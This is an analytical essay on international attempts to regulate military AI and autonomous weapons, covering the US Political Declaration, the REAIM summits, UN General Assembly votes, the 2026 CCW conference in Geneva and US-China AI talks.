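The State Department announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. Governments that endorse it promise ten measures. These bear most directly on the American debate:

- check that military AI complies with international law, for example through legal reviews
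- have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons
- train users and commanders to understand a system's limits and to resist automation bias
- give each system a well-defined purpose and test it rigorously throughout its life
- be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it

The Pentagon already had rules on most of these subjects in Directive 3000.09 and its ethical principles, so American officials were mainly asking other countries to copy them. Unlike the directive, the declaration covers all military AI, including targeting software such as Maven. The February version contained a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the State Department left it out of the November version.

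The declaration's 58 endorsers include most NATO members, Japan and South Korea, but not China, Russia or India. China's absence is unsurprising, since the United States wrote the text and Chinese diplomats want the UN to be the main forum for rules on AI. The declaration therefore mostly commits American allies to American practice, which may make joint operations easier but does nothing to limit China.

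The endorsers met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups on how to carry out the measures. There is no public sign that the Trump administration has withdrawn from the declaration or recruited new endorsers. The administration has cut the Pentagon's test office and Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties. Neither cut clearly breaks the declaration, because each government decides for itself how much testing is "appropriate". Nobody inspects the result, so a government can scale back its measures without withdrawing its endorsement.

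### Three summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. Each summit has ended with a voluntary text.

| Summit | Text | Endorsed by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | "Call to action" | More than 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | "Blueprint for action" | 61 countries | Yes | No |
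| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 20 principles | 35 of the 85 countries attending | No | No |

The 2023 text was very general. In Seoul, governments added more specific points, including human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The principles in Spain covered human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

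China sent a delegation to Seoul but declined to sign. The nuclear clause was probably not the obstacle, because Xi accepted similar wording two months later.

The American refusal in 2026 is harder to explain by the content of the principles, since most of them resemble ones the United States had been promoting. The refusal came less than four weeks after Hegseth's January memo. The administration was also quarrelling with European governments at the time, so it may have objected to joining them as much as to the principles. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the general problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do.

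### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly passes resolutions by majority vote, so no single country can block one, but its resolutions on weapons are not legally binding. Austria and other supporters of a treaty have used the Assembly to show how much backing they have.

| Resolution on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
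| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Abstained |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | For |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Abstained |

In its 2023 resolution, the UN General Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. A year later it arranged consultations in New York, and in 2025 it encouraged states to finish preparing the elements of an agreement for future negotiation. None of this required the Pentagon to change its weapons or tests. The United States still switched from support to opposition when the administration changed, joining Russia and North Korea in voting against the resolution.

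China's votes don't follow an obvious pattern. They are also weak evidence of what the PLA would accept, because a vote for more consultations requires very little of a government.

### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

In 2018 Chinese diplomats told the other CCW members that they favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper they proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. Under their definition, an unacceptable weapon has all of these characteristics:

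- it is lethal
- no person intervenes or controls it at any point in its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills and injures indiscriminately
- it learns from its surroundings, and its abilities can grow beyond what people expect

Critics argue that this definition would exempt every weapon China is likely to build. Few commanders would want a weapon they couldn't stop, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate ones. A Chinese version of the hypothetical drone swarm would fall outside the ban if its operator could recall it, or if its software stayed the same during the mission. An American version would need senior review twice. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, noted that on the day China announced its position in 2018, its air force published details of a competition for autonomous drone swarms.

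The critics are right about the effect of China's definition but have less evidence about the motive. If China wrote it to exclude its own programmes, it would not be the first country to do so. The United States did the same in 1995 with the ban on blinding lasers, which covered only "unenhanced vision".

Many other governments also want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, so the dispute is over where to draw the line. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, calls for a ban on weapons that target people and on any system whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Such a ban would affect both countries' programmes far more than the Chinese proposal would.

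At the CCW conference in November 2026, China was among the countries that said they supported or were open to a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. This position carried little risk for China, because its diplomats could expect Russia and the United States to resist a binding text and could still insist on their own definition if talks began.

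### The American case against binding rules

American governments of both parties have opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons. The latest version of their case is a working paper of 4 November 2026, which Edwards quotes. American diplomats proposed that the CCW's experts spend five more years on a non-binding instrument, and they gave several reasons:

- The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons.
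- Governments can adopt voluntary rules faster and update them as technology changes.
- A treaty would create separate legal regimes, because it would apply only to the countries that ratified it.
- Nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious.
- Autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians, so states should not "hamper responsible innovation".

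The point about updating is sound, since a treaty written around today's drones could become as outdated as the 1899 ban on gas projectiles. The worry about separate regimes also has some basis, because Russia's neighbours were bound by the landmine treaty while Russia was not.

The claim about civilians is plausible for some weapons, because a drone that recognizes its target may miss less often than an unguided rocket. But the diplomats wrote that state practice "demonstrates" the benefit, and the Pentagon has not published the failure rates needed to check this.

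The administration's preference for voluntary rules would also be more convincing if it had endorsed some, but nine months earlier it had declined to sign a voluntary text in Spain. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes the American position as largely leaving each state to impose its own controls, which differs from writing shared, non-binding rules.

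### Five days in Geneva

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on an agreement to start by the end of 2026, and the CCW's review conference of 16–20 November was the obvious place to launch them.

Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. They argued that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

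Some of that support was weak. Bot Mutiny lists France and Germany among 50 states that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate. A month later, the site's summary of the conference listed both, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. A government can want negotiations without wanting to sign the result, but these positions leave the size of the majority uncertain.

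Russian diplomats argued that existing law is sufficient and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. They also used procedure to slow the talks. A dispute over observers' rights stalled the opening day, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. On Friday, the Russian diplomats repeatedly took the floor to raise objections and propose small amendments, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

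Any of the CCW's 128 members could reject the final text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recorded how the draft weakened:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
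| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference adopted the last version on 21 November. A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and CCW members will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

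The loss of "protocol" may matter more than the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate", which attracted most of the attention. Experts who elaborate a text will still have to argue over its wording, much as negotiators would. But the CCW makes law through protocols. Unless states agree to write one, opponents can spend two years shaping the content and then refuse to make it binding.

Officials presented the result as progress. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the experts should work out which weapons the law of war forbids and which it allows states to regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view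 it positively or negatively. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants binding rules that keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, regretted that states had not agreed on a mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots called the agreed mandate "watered-down".

Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. That seems right about Russia but less so about the United States, which had wanted five years of work on an explicitly non-binding text and accepted two years without settling whether the text would be binding. Bot Mutiny reports that diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused the Russians of filibustering in bad faith but said the Americans had been looking for a compromise.

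Campaigners now want a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, as Canada and its partners did with landmines. The treaty would not bind the United States unless it joined, but it could still limit American operations if allies that joined refused to let American swarms operate from their territory. American diplomats would also have less influence over the treaty's definitions than they have in the CCW.

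### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently. The United States, Britain and France had made the nuclear commitment in 2022, but China's leader had not previously made it in a joint statement with an American president. Officials from the two countries had held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

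Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not define control or set up any way to check it. They also did not mention software that warns of an attack or recommends a response, so a president could make the final decision while relying on a false warning from an AI system.

The United States and China resumed talks on AI in September 2026 alongside trade negotiations. The official Chinese account described the talks as candid and constructive (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the US side, said Washington wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China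 are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They match closely, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. The two texts together are better evidence of agreement than one side's summary would be. The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

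An incident channel could help if, for example, a Chinese drone boat rammed an American destroyer because of a software fault. But seven weeks after the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The 1972 naval agreement worked partly because it gave captains specific rules and brought the American and Soviet navies together every year. Existing links between the American and Chinese armed forces have failed when needed. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

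Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, while the Geneva conference was under way. They and President Putin jointly declared that a nuclear war must never be fought, but announced no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

The next day Bessent described an understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

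A rule about "any" military decision would end a practice that dates from 1980, because a warship's automatic gun makes such a decision when it fires at a missile. Hardly anything would change under a rule about major operations, since no government launches a campaign without people. Even the imaginary drone swarm would comply, because a commander sends it out. The report quotes no Chinese official, and a week later Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

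Bot Mutiny reports that American delegates in Geneva mentioned the leaders' discussion of human control and remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. The administration may prefer a bargain with China to one with 127 other governments. That would be defensible, because an arms agreement is easier to reach with fewer parties, but a bargain with China would need a written text.

### Has anyone changed what they do?

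No public study has shown that the Political Declaration changed a government's conduct, for example by leading it to begin a review, lengthen a test or drop a weapon. Many endorsers already had policies under way, since NATO adopted principles for responsible military AI in 2021, and they might have introduced similar rules after 2023 without the declaration.

China's record also offers little support for the norm-setting argument. China endorsed the general text of 2023 but declined the more specific ones that followed. The PLA still has no published equivalent of Directive 3000.09. It may have secret rules, but those could not reassure American planners, and nobody could show that American diplomacy led to them.

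The nuclear pledge is the most likely to hold, mostly because neither leader has an obvious reason to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. For the same reason, it probably changed little. It could become useful later if an officer in either country proposed automating part of a launch decision, because a colleague could cite the president's pledge in objecting.

These results are just as much of a problem for the speed argument. None of the texts gives any foreign government or court the power to delay an American weapon. The reviews and tests that might delay one come from American law and Pentagon policy, which American officials can change without foreign approval. Even a binding CCW protocol would apply only to countries that consented to it, and American consent would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

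A supporter of the speed argument could answer that treaties also put pressure on countries that haven't joined them, as the landmine ban did on the United States. But that pressure lost its effect once the war in Ukraine changed American interests.

The overdue revision of Directive 3000.09 should show whether the Shenzhen understanding affects policy. If Trump and Xi agreed that humans must be involved in every military decision an AI system makes, the drafters will have to add a requirement that the 2023 version lacks, with exceptions for missile defence if the Navy is to keep using its guns in automatic mode. If the drafters leave the wording unchanged, the understanding probably covers only major operations that people would have ordered anyway.
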